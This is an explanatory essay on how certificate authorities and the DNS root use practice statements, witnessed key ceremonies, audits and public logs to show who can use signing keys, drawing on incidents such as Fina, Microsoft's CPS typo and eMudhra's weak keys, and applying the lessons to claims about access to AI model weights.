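# How certificate authorities and DNS root key ceremonies prove who can use a key, and what that offers for claims about access to AI model weights

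## Signing keys, certificate authorities and model weights

A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that signs certificates stating which public key belongs to which website. Web browsers rely on those certificates to tell a bank's server from an impostor's. The Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use, has a similar arrangement with a single signing key at the top. Both work only while the right people, and nobody else, can use a small number of secret keys. Over decades, the organisations that hold these keys have developed published rules, witnessed ceremonies, audits and public logs to show outsiders who can use them.

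Companies that build large AI models have a similar claim to prove about their own secret, the weights, which are the numbers that make a model work. When a developer says that few people can access the weights, outsiders cannot see whether that is true. How far the practices of certificate authorities and key ceremonies could help depends on what they prove about signing keys.

### Key pairs and signatures

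A key pair consists of a private key, which its holder keeps secret and uses to sign, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. The two are mathematically linked, but working out the private key from the public one should take too long to be practical.

RSA, a scheme from the 1970s that many CAs still use, is the easiest to follow. The holder multiplies two prime numbers to get *n*, then picks two exponents, *e* and *d*, that undo each other: raise a number to the power *d*, keep the remainder after dividing by *n*, do the same with *e*, and the original number comes back. The holder publishes *n* and *e* and keeps *d*. To sign a document, software first boils it down to a number *h*, its hash, and computes *s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*. Anyone else can compute *s*^*e* mod *n* and compare the result with their own hash of the document. (Real signatures pad the hash first.)

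With *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, a document whose hash is 5 gets the signature 5^7 mod 33 = 14, and a checker confirms that 14^3 mod 33 = 5. If someone alters the document, the hash changes and the check fails. Anyone can split 33 into 3 and 11 and work out *d*, but the oldest root key that Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit CA, has in service is 4,096 bits long, which gives *n* more than 1,200 digits.

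A valid signature proves that somebody used the private key to sign that exact document, but it doesn't show who. An employee doing their job, a contractor exceeding their authority and a thief with a copy of the key would all produce equally valid signatures.

### One visit to a website

Suppose someone opens a site that uses a Let’s Encrypt certificate. The server sends the certificate, a small file with the site's name, the site's public key, an expiry date and a signature made with some other key. The server also signs a piece of fresh data from the connection, which shows that it holds the private key matching the public one in the file. So far the visitor's browser knows only that the server has a key and a file with a name in it. To believe the file, the browser has to follow a chain of signatures upwards. One of the default chains that Let’s Encrypt publishes runs:

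site certificate ← YR1 ← Root YR ← ISRG Root X1

The browser checks the site certificate with YR1's public key. A second certificate, signed with Root YR's key, certifies YR1's key, and a third, signed with ISRG Root X1's key, certifies Root YR's. The chain ends there because the browser's maker has already put ISRG Root X1 in the root store, the browser's built-in list of trusted roots. The last step is needed because Let's Encrypt generated Root YR in September 2025 and the major root stores do not yet include it. YR1's key signs website certificates every day, but the root keys sign so rarely that they can stay disconnected from any network.

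According to Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* on certificates in its Chrome browser, Chrome checks dates as well as signatures, rejects any chain that passes through a blocked CA, and enforces Certificate Transparency (CT), a system of public logs of certificates. If Chrome does not recognise the CA, the visitor may get a warning page.

Browser and operating-system makers decide which CAs their software trusts, and on what conditions, through root programs. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires a CA to apply for a place in the root store and to follow the Baseline Requirements, the minimum rules that CAs and browser makers agree on in the CA/Browser Forum. If a CA breaks the rules, Google may remove its root. That threat is probably the main reason CAs answer outsiders' questions at all, since few customers would buy certificates that set off warnings.

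### Using a key without stealing it

A root store holds the root certificates of many CAs, and any of them can issue a certificate for any site. Even if a bank buys all its certificates from one CA, browsers will accept a certificate in the bank's name from any of the others. *The DNS-Based Authentication of Named Entities (DANE) Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol* (Hoffman and Schlyter, 2012), a standard that offers an alternative, calls the CA model "fundamentally vulnerable" for this reason.

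The forgery is simple. An attacker makes a fresh key pair, puts the bank's name and the new public key into a certificate, and gets a trusted CA's key to sign it. The attacker then intercepts a customer's connection to the bank and presents the certificate. Every signature in the chain is genuine, so the browser has no cryptographic ground for refusing. (Chrome would also want evidence that the certificate is in the public logs, which exposes the forgery but does not prevent it.)

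An attacker needs only one signature from the CA, not a copy of its key. The CA's equipment can produce that signature in a fraction of a second. Hoffman and Schlyter warned about a CA that fails to protect "its secrets and capabilities", and the capability to sign matters as much as the secret key. The CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements* (2026) similarly treat a private key as compromised if an unauthorised person has learned its value or has merely "had access to it".

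Signing keys can also be misused without being stolen. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian CA named Fina used its own live signing key to issue twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, which runs the public DNS service at that address. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives Fina's explanation that it was testing its own systems and entered the addresses incorrectly. The certificates could have helped someone impersonate the service, though Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had. An attacker would also have needed the certificates' private keys, a way to intercept traffic, and victims whose software trusted Fina. Microsoft's root store included Fina by default, but those of Apple, Android, Chrome and Mozilla did not.

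Theft is still worse in one respect, because a thief with a copy of the key can go on signing for years, on any computer, without leaving a record at the CA. Someone who misuses the key on the CA's own equipment has to stop when they lose access, although the certificates they issued can still be used afterwards (each of Fina's was valid for a year). But a CA that promised only that nobody had stolen its key would leave out a large part of the danger, because outsiders need to know who can sign with the key.

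### The key at the top of the DNS

The DNS originally gave computers no way to tell a genuine answer from a forged one. DNSSEC adds signatures, in a chain that starts at the root of the naming system. The key signing key (KSK) signs only other keys, chiefly the zone signing key (ZSK). The ZSK signs the rest of the root's data, including the records used to authenticate the keys of "com", which are used to authenticate those of example.com. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies*, ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, operates the KSK, and the company Verisign operates the ZSK. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, a schedule from the part of ICANN that manages the root, shows that the KSK is used about four times a year, usually to sign ZSKs for a three-month period. The present KSK, KSK-2024, took over on 11 October 2026, according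 to the dates in IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. Computers that check DNSSEC signatures keep a copy of its public half, much as browsers keep their root stores. Hoffman and Schlyter preferred this design to the web's because a signer can authenticate only names beneath its own, so the holder of the "com" keys cannot forge anything for "org". Every name is beneath the root, so ICANN takes great care over who can use the KSK.

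### What a hardware security module prevents

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that holds a private key and uses it without revealing it. A computer sends the HSM data to sign and gets back a signature, so someone who breaks into that computer cannot simply copy the key.

The intruder can, however, send the HSM any certificate they choose. The HSM cannot check who owns the name in a certificate, so it signs any request that comes through the usual channel while the key is active. DigiNotar, a Dutch CA that was broken into in 2011, kept its keys in an HSM and activated them with smartcards. According to the investigators' report quoted in Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers*, it could supply almost no records of when anyone had used the cards. An HSM would not have prevented Fina's mistake either, because the request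 came from people entitled to make it.

Operators keep copies of a key in several HSMs because a hardware fault could destroy a key held in only one. IANA lists a ceremony on 26 April 2024 at which ICANN generated KSK-2024, and another on 17 July at which it imported the key into further equipment. HSMs also have to be replaced. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, recount that ICANN generated a new KSK in 2023 and then retired it unused, because the HSMs had reached the end of their manufacturer's support and the key would have outlived them. ICANN moved to another vendor's devices and generated KSK-2024 there. Saying that a key is in an HSM therefore only partly explains who can use it. A full explanation would also need to cover how many devices hold the key, who can activate each one, and what became of the old ones.

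### Model weights, and four grades of evidence

An AI model such as a chatbot is a program that does a great deal of arithmetic on its input. The weights are the numbers it uses in that arithmetic, and it learns them through enormously expensive training. They are stored in ordinary files, so anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's knowledge, and can also train it further to remove the developer's restrictions, and the developer has no way to take the copy back.

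So suppose a developer announces that only forty named engineers can copy the weights of its newest model. That is a weight-access claim: a statement about who can read, copy or move the weights of a given model. How could an outsider tell whether it is true? The difficulty lies in the word "only". It is easy enough to show that the forty have access. The claim is about everybody else, including the administrator whose old account still works and the intruder nobody has noticed. A CA has the same difficulty with its signing key, and the evidence that CAs and ICANN have learned to offer comes in four grades:

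1. The holder says so.
2. An auditor says so.
3. Independent witnesses saw it.
4. Anyone can check it.

An example of the first is Let's Encrypt's statement that its root keys are "kept safely offline". That may well be true, but a reader of the statement has only Let's Encrypt's word for it.

For the second, the Baseline Requirements call for an audit report, in which a qualified auditor gives an opinion on whether a CA's processes and controls comply with the rules. The auditor has no stake in defending a signing key and has visited the CA's facility. The public sees the auditor's conclusion but has to trust that the auditor checked the right things.

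ICANN aims for the third grade when it uses the KSK. According to CircleID, staff take the HSM out of a safe and follow a detailed script, and volunteers from the internet community, called Trusted Community Representatives, provide the credentials that activate the HSM. Verisign's staff and external auditors are also in the room, sometimes with guests. Several people with different employers can then confirm what they saw the key do that day, but not what happened on days when they were absent.

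Fina's certificates provide the fourth. In *Incident Report*, posted to a public mailing list on 3 September 2025, Zhang (2025) reported that Fina appeared to have improperly issued certificates for 1.1.1.1 and that three of them were still valid. The certificates were in the CT logs, which anyone can search. Zhang didn't need access to a building or confidential documents, and readers could check the report by looking up the same certificates. A claim is publicly checkable in this sense when someone with no special access can test it against published evidence.

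The grades apply to individual claims, so one organisation can earn several of them in the same week. The evidence that Fina had signed the certificates was grade four. Fina also told Cloudflare that the matching private keys had never left its controlled environment and that it had destroyed them. An attacker would have needed those keys to use the certificates, but the evidence for Fina's claims about them was only grade one. Cloudflare wrote that it had "no way to verify this" and kept looking for signs of misuse.

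The fourth grade also does not guarantee that anybody will check the logs. The first of the certificates dated from February 2024, about eighteen months before the report to the mailing list. Cloudflare's service for alerting customers to suspicious certificates missed these, partly because it did not raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. The discovery also took luck, because Zhang could not have found the certificates if Fina had left them out of the logs. Most DNS software would still have accepted them, since it does not require logging as browsers do.

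## Stating who may use the key: certification practice statements

Root programs require every CA to publish a certification practice statement (CPS), a long document that sets out how the CA operates and who may use its keys. They require this because an auditor or browser maker can't show that a CA broke a promise as vague as calling its keys "secure".

### Policies, practice statements and the common outline

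*RFC 3647* (Chokhani, Ford and colleagues, 2003), a framework that security engineers and lawyers wrote together, provides the usual definitions. A certificate policy is a named set of rules for certificates, which many CAs can share. A certification practice statement (CPS) is one CA's account of how it issues, manages and revokes certificates. The Baseline Requirements are a certificate policy (CA/Browser Forum, *Latest Baseline Requirements*). So where they require at least two people to handle a key, a CA's CPS should explain which people do so and what each of them does. Some CAs, such as Certum in Poland, put their own policy and practices into a single document.

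Chokhani and colleagues also drew up a common outline, and the Baseline Requirements use its numbering. A reader can open two CAs' statements at the same number and compare the answers. These are the parts that bear most on who can use a key:

| Section | What the CA has to explain |
|---|---|
| 5.2.1 Trusted roles | Which jobs carry power over the keys |
| 5.2.2 Number of individuals required per task | How many people must act together |
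| 5.4 Audit logging | Which events the CA records, and how it protects the records |
| 6.2.2 Multi-person control | How many holders, out of how many, can operate the key |
| 6.2.8 Activating private keys | Who switches a key on, and how |
| 6.4 Activation data | Who holds the PINs, passphrases or key shares needed to switch it on |
| 8 Compliance audit | Who checks all this, and how often |

In 2003, the writer of a CPS could choose which topics to cover. CAs that browsers trust no longer have that choice. *CA Self-Assessment of CP/CPS and Compliance to CABF's Baseline Requirements* (2022), a checklist for CAs under review, requires them to follow the outline and leave no section blank, which makes a weak answer hard to hide. *Number of persons required per task* (Groep, 2001), a page from the CPS of a Dutch research-computing CA, stated that no role there required a second person to be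 present. Anyone worried about a lone insider could quickly find this weakness.

### Two answers about the number of people

Entrust's *Procedural Controls for the CA*, from the CPS for a certificate service that the company hosts, states a typical modern rule. Only staff in trusted roles may back up, store or recover the CA's private keys, and two of them must act together under "dual control". This is a real commitment, because one employee restoring a backup alone would break it. But the rule does not cover signing, so a reader who wants to know who can get a signature has to turn to the part on activation.

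ICANN publishes an equivalent for the DNS root, a DNSSEC Practice Statement that it adapted from an old Verisign CPS. The sixth edition, IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020), requires at least seven people from four roles to reach and activate an HSM. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness open the safe room, two safe controllers open the safes, and three of the seven crypto officers (the volunteers at ICANN's ceremonies) unlock the deposit boxes that hold the activation material. Nobody may hold two of the roles. If a recording of a ceremony showed only two crypto officers, any viewer could tell that ICANN had broken its own rule.

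ICANN and its affiliate can also change the rule. A committee of their own representatives amends the statement, decides at its "sole discretion" which changes are material, and can put an update into force by publishing it. Outsiders do get a dated record. IANA's *Policies and Procedures* gives 15 March 2024 as the effective date of the seventh edition and lists sixteen supporting documents that the committee reviews annually. Similarly, at least once a year CAs must review the CPS, raise its version number and add a dated entry to its changelog, even if they change nothing else. A reader can then work out which promises were in force on the day the CA issued a particular certificate.

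### The typo in Microsoft's CPS

Under the Baseline Requirements, a certificate is misissued if the CA broke either the common rules or its own CPS in issuing it. The CA must then revoke the certificate within five days of finding out, which means announcing, before the certificate expires, that browsers should stop accepting it. Auditors also compare a CA's practice with its CPS, but only once a year. A 2025 case involving Microsoft showed how broadly the revocation rule applies.

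Version 3.2.4 of Microsoft PKI Services' *Certification Practice Statement (CPS)* (2024), published on 21 July 2024, wrongly stated that certificates with RSA keys did not carry a flag called keyEncipherment, which permits a site's key to encrypt other keys. Somebody had added the line while moving text into tables. Microsoft had always set the flag and continued to do so. Microsoft PKI Services' *Failure to Revoke in 5 Days for 1962829*, the company's public incident report, counts 100,322,979 affected certificates, of which 75,361,465 were still valid. An outside researcher pointed out the mismatch on 25 April 2025, four days after Microsoft had replaced the faulty version.

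The only thing wrong with the certificates was that they contradicted a document. One commenter on the report compared revoking them to "recalling washing machines because of a typo in the manual". Microsoft accepted that the rule applied but missed the deadline. Software checks for revoked certificates in lists that CAs publish. Revoking everything at once would have increased Microsoft's lists to more than 600 megabytes, when it was aiming for at most 10, so it revoked the certificates in weekly batches. By late August it had revoked about 7.6 million, and almost 37 million others had expired before it revoked them.

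This was probably an absurd response to the typo, but it exposed a real weakness. Microsoft had known that its lists were too big for a mass revocation and hadn't finished fixing them, so it would have had the same problem if the certificates had been dangerous.

Another mismatch followed in July 2025, this time because the certificates were wrong rather than the CPS. Microsoft PKI Services' *End Entity Certificate Mis-issuance against CPS (BasicConstraints)* (2025) reports that 784 certificates lacked a field that the Baseline Requirements make optional but Microsoft's own CPS required. Microsoft's checking tools tested only the common rules, so they had passed the certificates. Monitoring added after the typo caught them, and by the next evening Microsoft had revoked all but 14, which had already expired.

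When a certificate and a CPS disagree, an outsider can't tell from the disagreement alone which one is wrong. A root program that excused clerical errors would therefore often have to rely on the CA's explanation. Microsoft's explanation of the typo was convincing because its customers relied on a version of the web's encryption protocol that needs the flag, but other CAs won't always have such good evidence.

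### Does the rule reward vague drafting?

The serious objection to the five-day rule is that CAs can protect themselves by writing less. *Results of 2025 Roundtable Discussion* (Wilson, 2025) summarises a meeting of 43 people from the Mozilla community, some of whom complained of a "perverse incentive" to put nothing in a CPS beyond what the rules already require. A CA that describes an extra precaution gains little in the market and adds a commitment it could breach, a risk it avoids by promising only to follow the Baseline Requirements.

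Ponds-White (2026), in *CP/CPS Content Consistency Proposal*, a mailing-list thread started by an employee of Amazon's CA, suggested that CAs which adopt the Baseline Requirements by reference should omit details of practices that those rules require. Readers learn little from a hundred CAs copying the same paragraph, and Ryan Hurst agreed on this point in his reply, but he objected that CAs can still choose how to meet a requirement. When a flaw turned up in 2022 in one method of checking who controls a domain, root programs needed to know quickly which other CAs used that method, and a CPS that promises only "approved methods" would not have helped. Hurst also cited a CPS under which certificates "may be backdated by a few hours", which sets no exact limit.

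Hurst feared that vague statements would also lead to vague audits. Jim Scardelis, an auditor, disagreed in the same thread. Auditors under WebTrust, the main scheme for CAs, work from its published criteria. They compare practice with the CPS, but get most of their evidence from internal procedures, interviews and system settings. If Scardelis is right, vague drafting does less harm to auditors, who can examine a CA's internal operations, than to outsiders like the researcher who caught Microsoft's typo, who had only the CPS and the certificates.

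The objection is right about the incentive, but it supports changing the penalty, not dropping the detail. The roundtable discussed letting a CA correct a harmless error publicly, with a note explaining what had been wrong and for how long. That seems sensible. The CA/Browser Forum's *Final Minutes for the CAB Forum plenary Meeting March 26, 2026* (2026) records a riskier proposal, which would let a CA mark areas of its CPS where a breach would bring a slower revocation deadline, or no revocation at all, so long as the CPS was stricter than the common rules. Any promise that went beyond the minimum could then be broken with almost no penalty. The members had not settled the matter by September 2026. They were still working out what problems revocation is meant to solve, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Posts by tag Minutes* (2026).

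A certificate doesn't show who used the key to sign it, so outsiders can't use it to check a CPS's claims about access. They could check Microsoft's claim about keyEncipherment because the flag appears in every certificate. If the typo had instead been in section 5.2.2, stating three people per task when Microsoft used two, the certificates would have looked the same. The five-day rule would in principle still apply to a certificate that one person had signed when the CPS required two, but someone would first have to discover the violation.

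### Scope follows capability

A claim about access also has to settle whom it covers. Counting only the people who use the key in their work leaves out everyone who could use it but isn't supposed to. The rules for CAs avoid this because they are based on capability. The Baseline Requirements apply to all CAs "within a chain of trust", from the root down to each CA beneath it. An organisation's internal certificates are exempt only if no browser or operating-system maker distributes its root. A CA is therefore covered if the public's software would accept its signatures, whatever the CA means to do with them. After the typo, for example, Microsoft planned a set of standby CAs that would issue nothing until an emergency. They are in scope even while idle, because each could produce a certificate that browsers accept.

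The DNS root operator applies the same idea to people. IANA's 2020 statement counts anyone at ICANN or its affiliate, including contractors, as trusted if they can "have access to or control operations that may materially affect" the key's generation or protection. The trusted roles include system administrators as well as crypto officers, although signing is not part of an administrator's job. The word "materially" leaves some room for judgement, so readers have to trust ICANN to decide who meets the definition.

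Microsoft's 784 faulty certificates show why intent is a poor guide to what will be issued. They came from templates the company created in July 2020 and left unused for almost five years. Throughout that time, Microsoft could truthfully have said that nobody was issuing certificates from them. In early 2025 it allowed some customers to use old templates without checking the templates against its current CPS, and by April the faulty certificates had started to appear.

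### Rewriting a claim about weights

"Access to weights is strictly limited" has all the faults of a vague CPS. A developer whose weights were open to 4,000 employees could publish that sentence, since 4,000 is a limit. Suppose an invented developer wanted to make it testable for a model called A. Its version might cover the object, the roles, the number of people, the approvals and the exceptions as follows:

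1. This statement covers every complete copy of Model A's weights, including backups, copies on rented servers, and any version we have made by training the model further.
2. Only storage administrators, deployment engineers and security responders can read, copy or move these weights. We place in these roles anyone who could give themselves that ability, and anyone at a supplier who has it.
3. On 1 December 2026 the three roles had 40 holders, six of them employees of our cloud provider. Apart from the case in statement 5, copying the weights off our servers takes two people from different roles.
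4. Before each such copy, a security officer who holds none of the three roles approves it in writing and records the destination and the reason.
5. Four security responders hold emergency credentials that let one person make a copy without a colleague or prior approval. They must report each use within 24 hours. They used the credentials twice in the past year, and we allow no other exceptions.

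An auditor could show any of these statements to be false by finding a backup the developer forgot to list in its inventory, a forty-first person with the right permissions, or a copy with no approval on file. The statements name roles rather than people, as a CPS does, so that a thief can't use them as a list of people to bribe.

The fifth is the least comfortable to publish. The emergency credentials work just as well when there is no emergency, so by the capability test any one of four people can copy the weights alone on any day of the year. The original sentence did not indicate this, and a developer would naturally describe the emergency procedure as a rare exception to the two-person rule.

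A developer that publishes numbers will also sometimes get them wrong. Suppose it discovers that the roles had 43 holders on 1 December, not the 40 it reported. If the penalty is as blunt as the one Microsoft faced, the developer will probably write "fewer than 100" in the next edition. A better rule would require a new version that gives the right number, leaves the old one visible and explains the mistake, as the Mozilla roundtable suggested for CPSs. A correction would not be enough if one of the three uncounted people had copied the weights.

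## Generating a root key in front of an auditor

A CPS can correctly list everyone the CA allows to use a key and still miss someone who copied it beforehand. A private key is only a number, so if an engineer generates one on a laptop and then loads it into an HSM, the HSM protects its own copy but not the one on the laptop. Even if the CA later adds safes, smartcards, cameras and yearly audits, anyone who kept the laptop's copy can still sign for as long as browsers trust the root, which may be twenty years.

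Root programs therefore want evidence about the moment a key is created. CAs provide it by holding a key ceremony, a scripted and recorded event where staff generate the key in front of witnesses.

### What section 6.1.1.1 requires

Under section 6.1.1.1 of the CA/Browser Forum's Baseline Requirements, a CA must write a key generation script and follow it when generating a root key. The CA must either record the whole process on video or have a qualified auditor witness it. In either case, a qualified auditor must then issue a report giving an opinion on whether the CA followed its ceremony and on the controls used to keep the key pair intact and confidential. The latest release of the Requirements, published on 2 December 2026, dealt with "High Risk" language, not key generation.

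The same duties apply to the key of an intermediate CA (one whose certificate a root has signed) if a separate company runs it. If the root's operator or an affiliate runs it, the script and the witness or video change from a "shall" to a "should", which in standards language means the CA may skip them if it has a good reason. The auditor's report is then neither required nor recommended.

Judged by what a thief could do with it, an intermediate's key deserves much the same care as a root's. It is just as powerful unless the root has restricted it, and it can't stay offline. There are still reasons for the lighter rule, since CAs replace intermediates more often than roots, auditors are expensive, and a browser maker can block a bad intermediate without removing the root above it.

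Some duties apply to every CA key, whoever operates it. The CA must generate the key in a physically secured place, inside an HSM that meets the standard disclosed in its policy or CPS. Staff must hold trusted roles and work under multiple-person control and split knowledge, so no one person can complete the job or learn a whole secret. The CA must also log what it does and maintain controls that give reasonable assurance that it generated and protected the key as its CPS describes.

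### A ceremony, step by step

Scripts differ from one CA to another, but a typical ceremony goes roughly like this:

1. **Checking the equipment.** Staff read out the serial numbers of the HSM and of the tamper-evident bag it arrived in, and a witness compares them with the delivery records. They start a laptop that has no network connection and compare the hash of its software with one they worked out in advance.
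2. **Initialising the HSM.** Staff wipe the device, so that no earlier key or user account remains, and check its firmware version and security settings.
3. **Issuing activation cards.** The HSM divides its activation secret among several smartcards. Each goes to a different person, and a set number of them must be present to use the key.
4. **Generating the key.** An operator enters a command, and the HSM picks random numbers and computes the key pair from them.
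5. **Recording the fingerprint.** The HSM outputs the public key. Software computes its hash, the fingerprint, which someone reads aloud while the others write it down. The new key also signs its own root certificate, which gets a fingerprint too.
6. **Backing up.** The HSM encrypts the private key, which engineers call wrapping, and a second HSM unwraps it internally. Staff check that the copy works.
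7. **Sealing.** Staff switch everything off, put the HSMs and cards into new numbered bags, lock them in safes and sign the completed script.

The fourth step is the purpose of the ceremony, but it gives witnesses the least to observe. A good witness concentrates on the earlier steps, when a tampered device or a pre-existing key would have to be introduced, and on the fingerprint, which is the only link between that day's events and the certificate that ends up in people's browsers.

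Encryption Consulting, which advises on such systems, says a root ceremony produces the key pair, the root certificate and an "evidence package" for auditors. The public normally gets the certificate and a short report based on the evidence, but not the evidence itself.

### What the auditor gives an opinion on

Let's Encrypt generated Root YR and a companion, Root YE, at a ceremony in Utah on 3 September 2025. Root YR appeared in the certificate chain described earlier. The accounting firm BDO USA attended the ceremony, and its *Report of the Independent Accountant*, dated 30 September 2025, is a good example of what an outsider gets to read.

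BDO gives an opinion on a written assertion by Let's Encrypt's management, signed by its executive director, Josh Aas, rather than on its own description of the ceremony. Management asserts that it followed its CPS, wrote an appropriate and detailed script, carried out every procedure in it, and met the requirements on the room, the people and the HSM. BDO's opinion is that the assertion is "fairly stated, in all material respects".

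To reach that opinion, BDO's staff reviewed the script against industry practice and watched all the procedures in person. During the ceremony they tested the controls over the private keys, including the backup copies and the physical keys, tokens and passwords that give access to them.

The published document does not include the script. It also omits how many people took part, who holds the cards, how many backups there are and which HSM model Let's Encrypt used. BDO's opinion covers only the key generation operations in Utah, so readers have to consult the yearly audits to learn what happened to the keys in the following months.

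Anyone can check which root certificates the report covers, because an attachment gives each one's SHA-256 fingerprint. The fingerprint for Root YR begins E57B7E6F, and a reader can download the certificate, compute its hash and compare all 64 characters. A match proves that BDO's opinion concerns this certificate and not another with the same name. For everything else about the ceremony, the reader relies on BDO's word, which is the second of the four grades of evidence.

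These reports all use similar wording. *TrustAsia KGC Report 20240614* (2024), on a ceremony the CA TrustAsia held on 15 May 2024, gives an almost identical opinion under the same WebTrust criterion, 4.1. The standard wording makes it easy to see whether a CA passed, but not whether its ceremony was excellent or only adequate.

In 2016, BDO gave the CA SSL.com a qualified opinion (one with a stated exception) because SSL.com had not met criterion 4.1. BDO listed problems with the procedures for storing the hardware and activation materials securely after the ceremony, with evidence of an independent witness or a video, and with physical security requirements for the location. These problems don't mean that anyone copied a key, but a CA with poor records has little evidence to show a sceptic, even if its ceremony was secure.

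### The private key that was 4

On 30 April 2025 the Indian CA eMudhra held a ceremony to create keys for new intermediates. On 17 October 2026 a security researcher told eMudhra and the main browser and operating-system makers that the private keys of eight of these intermediates were compromised. In *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, Helme (2026) recounts recovering all eight keys from the intermediates' public certificates in less than a second on a laptop.

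They were elliptic-curve keys, which work differently from RSA keys. The private key is a number *d*, and the public key is the point *d* × *G*, which is *d* copies of a fixed point *G* added together under the curve's own rules of arithmetic. Computing the public key from *d* is quick, but recovering *d* from the public key is impractical as long as *d* is a random choice from the roughly 10^115 possibilities on the curve that eMudhra used. eMudhra's private keys were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. Helme found them by computing 1 × *G*, 2 × *G*, 3 × *G* and so on until the result matched the public key in the certificate.

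The researcher, who gave the name Wayne, proved the point by signing the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with all eight keys. The disclosure page, *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), includes the signatures and the commands for checking them. An outsider who has a key can easily prove it this way, but no signature can prove that outsiders don't have the key.

*Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes eMudhra's preliminary explanations of how the ceremony produced such a key. Staff first generated a sound set of keys. eMudhra planned to export these to data centres in the United States and Europe, for customers who wanted their data kept in their own region, so it had approved adding a rehearsal of the export to its usual script. Staff wrapped the keys, unwrapped them and imported them again. The HSM then held two objects with the same label for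 each CA, and the re-imported ones contained different, very weak keys. Staff used the weak keys to request the certificates. eMudhra's root signed the requests, and another CA, Sectigo, signed certificates for the same keys in May.

Neither of the eMudhra statements that Hochstein quotes mentions an auditor. Since eMudhra ran both the root and the intermediates, the rules only recommended a witness or a video. On a strict reading, the full duties did apply once Sectigo signed, because eMudhra was a separate company, but by then the ceremony was over. eMudhra did have an auditor for its roots, whose *Independent Assurance Report* covers a February 2024 ceremony in Bangalore at which eMudhra generated ten root keys.

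An auditor in the room could easily have missed the mistake. eMudhra had approved the change to the script, so the auditor would have seen the staff following it correctly. Helme points out that the certificates also pass every structural check. But a witness could have insisted that the staff record each public key's fingerprint straight after generating it and compare it with that of the key in the certificate request. Different private keys have different public keys, so this comparison would have revealed the mismatch.

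The rules also had a gap, according to the CA/Browser Forum's minutes of 22 October 2026. The Baseline Requirements specified quality checks for RSA keys and required CAs to reject weak keys from customers, but they contained no explicit check for a weak elliptic-curve key that a CA had generated for itself. Aaron Gable of Let's Encrypt's parent organisation had already added a test for private keys that fit in one byte to ZLint, a tool that finds faults in certificates. Gable called the cutoff arbitrary. A known shortcut lets an attacker search the first 2^32 candidates (about 4.3 billion) in about 2^16 steps (65,000). The members planned a ballot to require checks on every key, and Ponds-White of Amazon's CA wanted the rule to make CAs run them before signing anything.

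eMudhra gave up its global website-certificate business within days, as Greig (2026) reported in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*. By its own account, only one of the CAs it created for export ever went into production. The public has since learned more about that ceremony than about most successful ones. Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2026), the public incident record, even has a spreadsheet from the company with the title "Issuer_HSM_Mapping".

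### What nobody in the room can see

Helme could find eMudhra's keys because they were tiny. A subtler fault would be much harder to notice. If someone had rigged an HSM so that they could predict its "random" numbers, the keys would look normal and pass Gable's test. Everyone at the ceremony would see only an operator enter a command and a message appear on a screen.

This can happen by accident. In 2017 researchers found that a widely used family of Infineon security chips, which had passed formal certification, produced RSA keys with a hidden pattern that made some of them practical to crack. Gable wants CAs to check every key for this flaw, known as ROCA, and for other weaknesses, but such checks catch only flaws that have already been discovered.

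Firmware raises a similar problem. Staff can read its version number aloud, but the firmware itself supplies that number, and a doctored version could display the right one. Certification gives limited assurance because a laboratory tests samples of a product, not the device used in the ceremony. A CA could reduce the risk by buying several HSMs through different suppliers and letting the witness choose which one to use, but this wouldn't protect against a fault present in all of them.

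Hidden copies are the hardest to rule out. A witness can confirm that staff made two backups, sealed both, and made no other copy by any visible means while the witness was watching. But the firmware could have leaked a third copy, or enough cardholders could meet the following week and make another.

### A witness, a video and a signature from the device

Many HSMs can provide a different sort of evidence, called key attestation. The manufacturer puts a signing key into each device at the factory. The device can then sign a statement about another key it holds. The statement typically includes the public half of that key and indicates whether the device generated the key and whether the key can leave the device. Anyone with the manufacturer's public key can check the signature.

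| | Auditor in the room | Video | HSM attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did staff follow the script? | Yes | Yes, wherever the camera pointed | No evidence |
| Did this HSM generate the key? | Only what the screen displays | Only what the screen displays | Yes, if the firmware is sound |
| Could an attacker predict the random numbers? | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Who can recheck it in ten years? | Nobody, though the report survives | Anyone with the recording | Anyone with the statement and the manufacturer's public key |

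Attestation would probably have helped at eMudhra. If the weak keys were re-imported objects, as the company told Google, then an attestation should have marked them as imported, and somebody might have asked why. Attestation wouldn't have revealed that one of the keys was 4. It also depends on the firmware, since a rigged device could sign a false statement. And because a root key needs backups, an attestation can truthfully guarantee at most that the key leaves the device only in encrypted form.

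Section 6.1.1.1 accepts either a live witness or a video. Only an auditor in the room can ask to see the back of the machine or stop the ceremony when a label looks odd, but investigators can rewatch a video years later, when they know what to look for. eMudhra's weak keys came to light more than 17 months after the ceremony, by which time most people would have forgotten which of two similar labels an operator picked. The public gains little from a video that stays in the CA's archive, whereas ICANN films its ceremonies for the DNS root and lets the public watch.

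A CA should provide all three for a key that may last twenty years. Doing so adds little work once everyone is in the room, and an attestation reveals nothing that would help a thief. The Baseline Requirements don't mandate an attestation.

### The moment to witness for model weights

Training adjusts a model's weights over weeks or months, and the software regularly saves a full copy, called a checkpoint, so that a hardware failure doesn't waste the whole run. No auditor could watch all of this. By the end, a developer may have hundreds of checkpoints, and one from the last week might be nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model.

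An auditor could watch the developer create the keys that protect the weights. At a ceremony much like a CA's, an HSM would generate a public key to encrypt the weights and a private key to decrypt them. If the developer then encrypted every stored copy this way, nobody could read the stored weights without using the private key. CAs have long experience of showing who can use such a key.

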